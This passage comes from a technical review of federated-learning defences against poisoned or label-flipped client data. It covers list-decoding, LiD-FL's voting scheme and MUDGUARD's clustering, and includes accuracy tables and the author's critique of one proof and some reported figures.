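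Conversely, if a task is learnable with k verified examples, a trainer with none can repeatedly draw k rows from the untrusted data and train a model on each set as if it were verified. After about (1/α)ᵏ draws, at least one set is likely to be entirely honest, so the resulting models form a valid list. With α = 0.3 and k = 10, that list has about 170,000 entries, whereas a trainer with ten checked patients needs to train only one model.

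### Keeping several models during training

Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, apply the idea of a list to federated learning. The server keeps q models and repeats these steps:

1. Pick one model and one client at random.
2. Let the client train the model on its own data, and add the result to the list as a new model.
3. Ask every client to vote for the model with the lowest loss on its own validation data.
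4. Discard the model with the fewest votes, which brings the list back to q models.

The list must have at least ⌊1/γ⌋ entries, where γ is a lower limit on the honest share that the server has to know in advance. Suppose the server believes that eight of the 20 hospitals are honest, so γ = 0.4 and q = 2, and each vote is among three models. If the eight honest hospitals agree on one model, the other 12 cannot give both of the other models more than six votes, so the server keeps the model the honest hospitals chose. If only six hospitals are honest, the other 14 can give seven votes to each of the other two models, and the server discards the only good model.

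Liu and colleagues prove that one model in the list approaches the best one if the loss is strongly convex and all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. Progress is slow because a round is sure to help only if it pairs the best model with an honest client. This happens in one round out of 5 when γ = 0.4 and q = 2, and in one out of 25 when γ = 0.2 and q = 5.

The theorem also requires many voting clients. Suppose γ = 0.4, each client's estimate of a model's loss is accurate 99% of the time, and the chance of losing the good model during 1,500 rounds must stay below 1.5%. The stated formula then requires 105 clients. But one step of the proof omits a square, and restoring it raises the number to about 770. The experiments had 35 clients, so the theorem does not explain their success.

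The table shows the test accuracy of logistic regression on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes. Corrupted clients reversed the order of the class labels and voted for the model with the highest loss.

| Corrupted clients | Plain averaging | Median | Geometric median | LiD-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 47% | 43% | 52% | 58% |
| 60% | 9% | 4% | 5% | 56% |
| 80% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 50% |

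With 60% of sources corrupted, a convolutional network reached 72% accuracy on the same data, compared with 33% for the best alternative. On CIFAR-10, it reached 51%, compared with 25% for the best alternative. The network results at 80% are less reliable because, for three of the four alternatives, they are identical to the results at 60% under every attack, which suggests a copying error.

The figures for LiD-FL are for the model in the final list that did best on the clients' test data. A server without correctly labelled examples could not identify that model, although honest clients could with their own data. Liu and colleagues also don't compare their method with a model that one honest client trains alone, so the results don't show how much honest clients gain by taking part.

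### What tells a clustering defence which group is honest

Clustering defences such as FLAME treat the smallest group of similar updates as malicious, so they need most sources to be honest. FedLAD discards redundant models, but this doesn't show which sources are honest.

In MUDGUARD, a system by Wang and colleagues, the server averages the updates within each cluster of clients and returns each average only to that cluster, so it never has to determine which cluster is honest. In tests on MNIST with 50% to 90% of 100 clients flipping labels, the honest clients' model was 96.4% to 97.4% accurate, compared with 96.9% to 97.7% when the same number of honest clients trained without any attack.

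The method depends on honest and flipped updates being easy to separate. With 60% of clients flipping labels, MUDGUARD's true-positive and true-negative rates were both about 92% to 93%, compared with 65% and 61% for FLAME. Most of the mistakes came early in training, when models trained on flipped labels did not yet differ much from the honest ones. Later rounds corrected these mistakes, so their main effect was to slow training. When the classes were very unevenly divided among clients, the honest clients' accuracy fell to 70.5%, but it was only 70.9% without an attack, so clustering added little to the drop in accuracy.

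A hospital that reversed its labels by mistake would not get this protection. In the MNIST tests, clients with flipped labels received a model that fit their own labels but had 0% accuracy on correct ones. The server would also have no basis for warning the hospital, because it does not identify which cluster has the wrong labels.

MUDGUARD therefore suits participants who want a model for their own use and have correct labels. A company that wants to offer one model to hospitals outside the group still has to choose between the clusters, which requires trusted patients.
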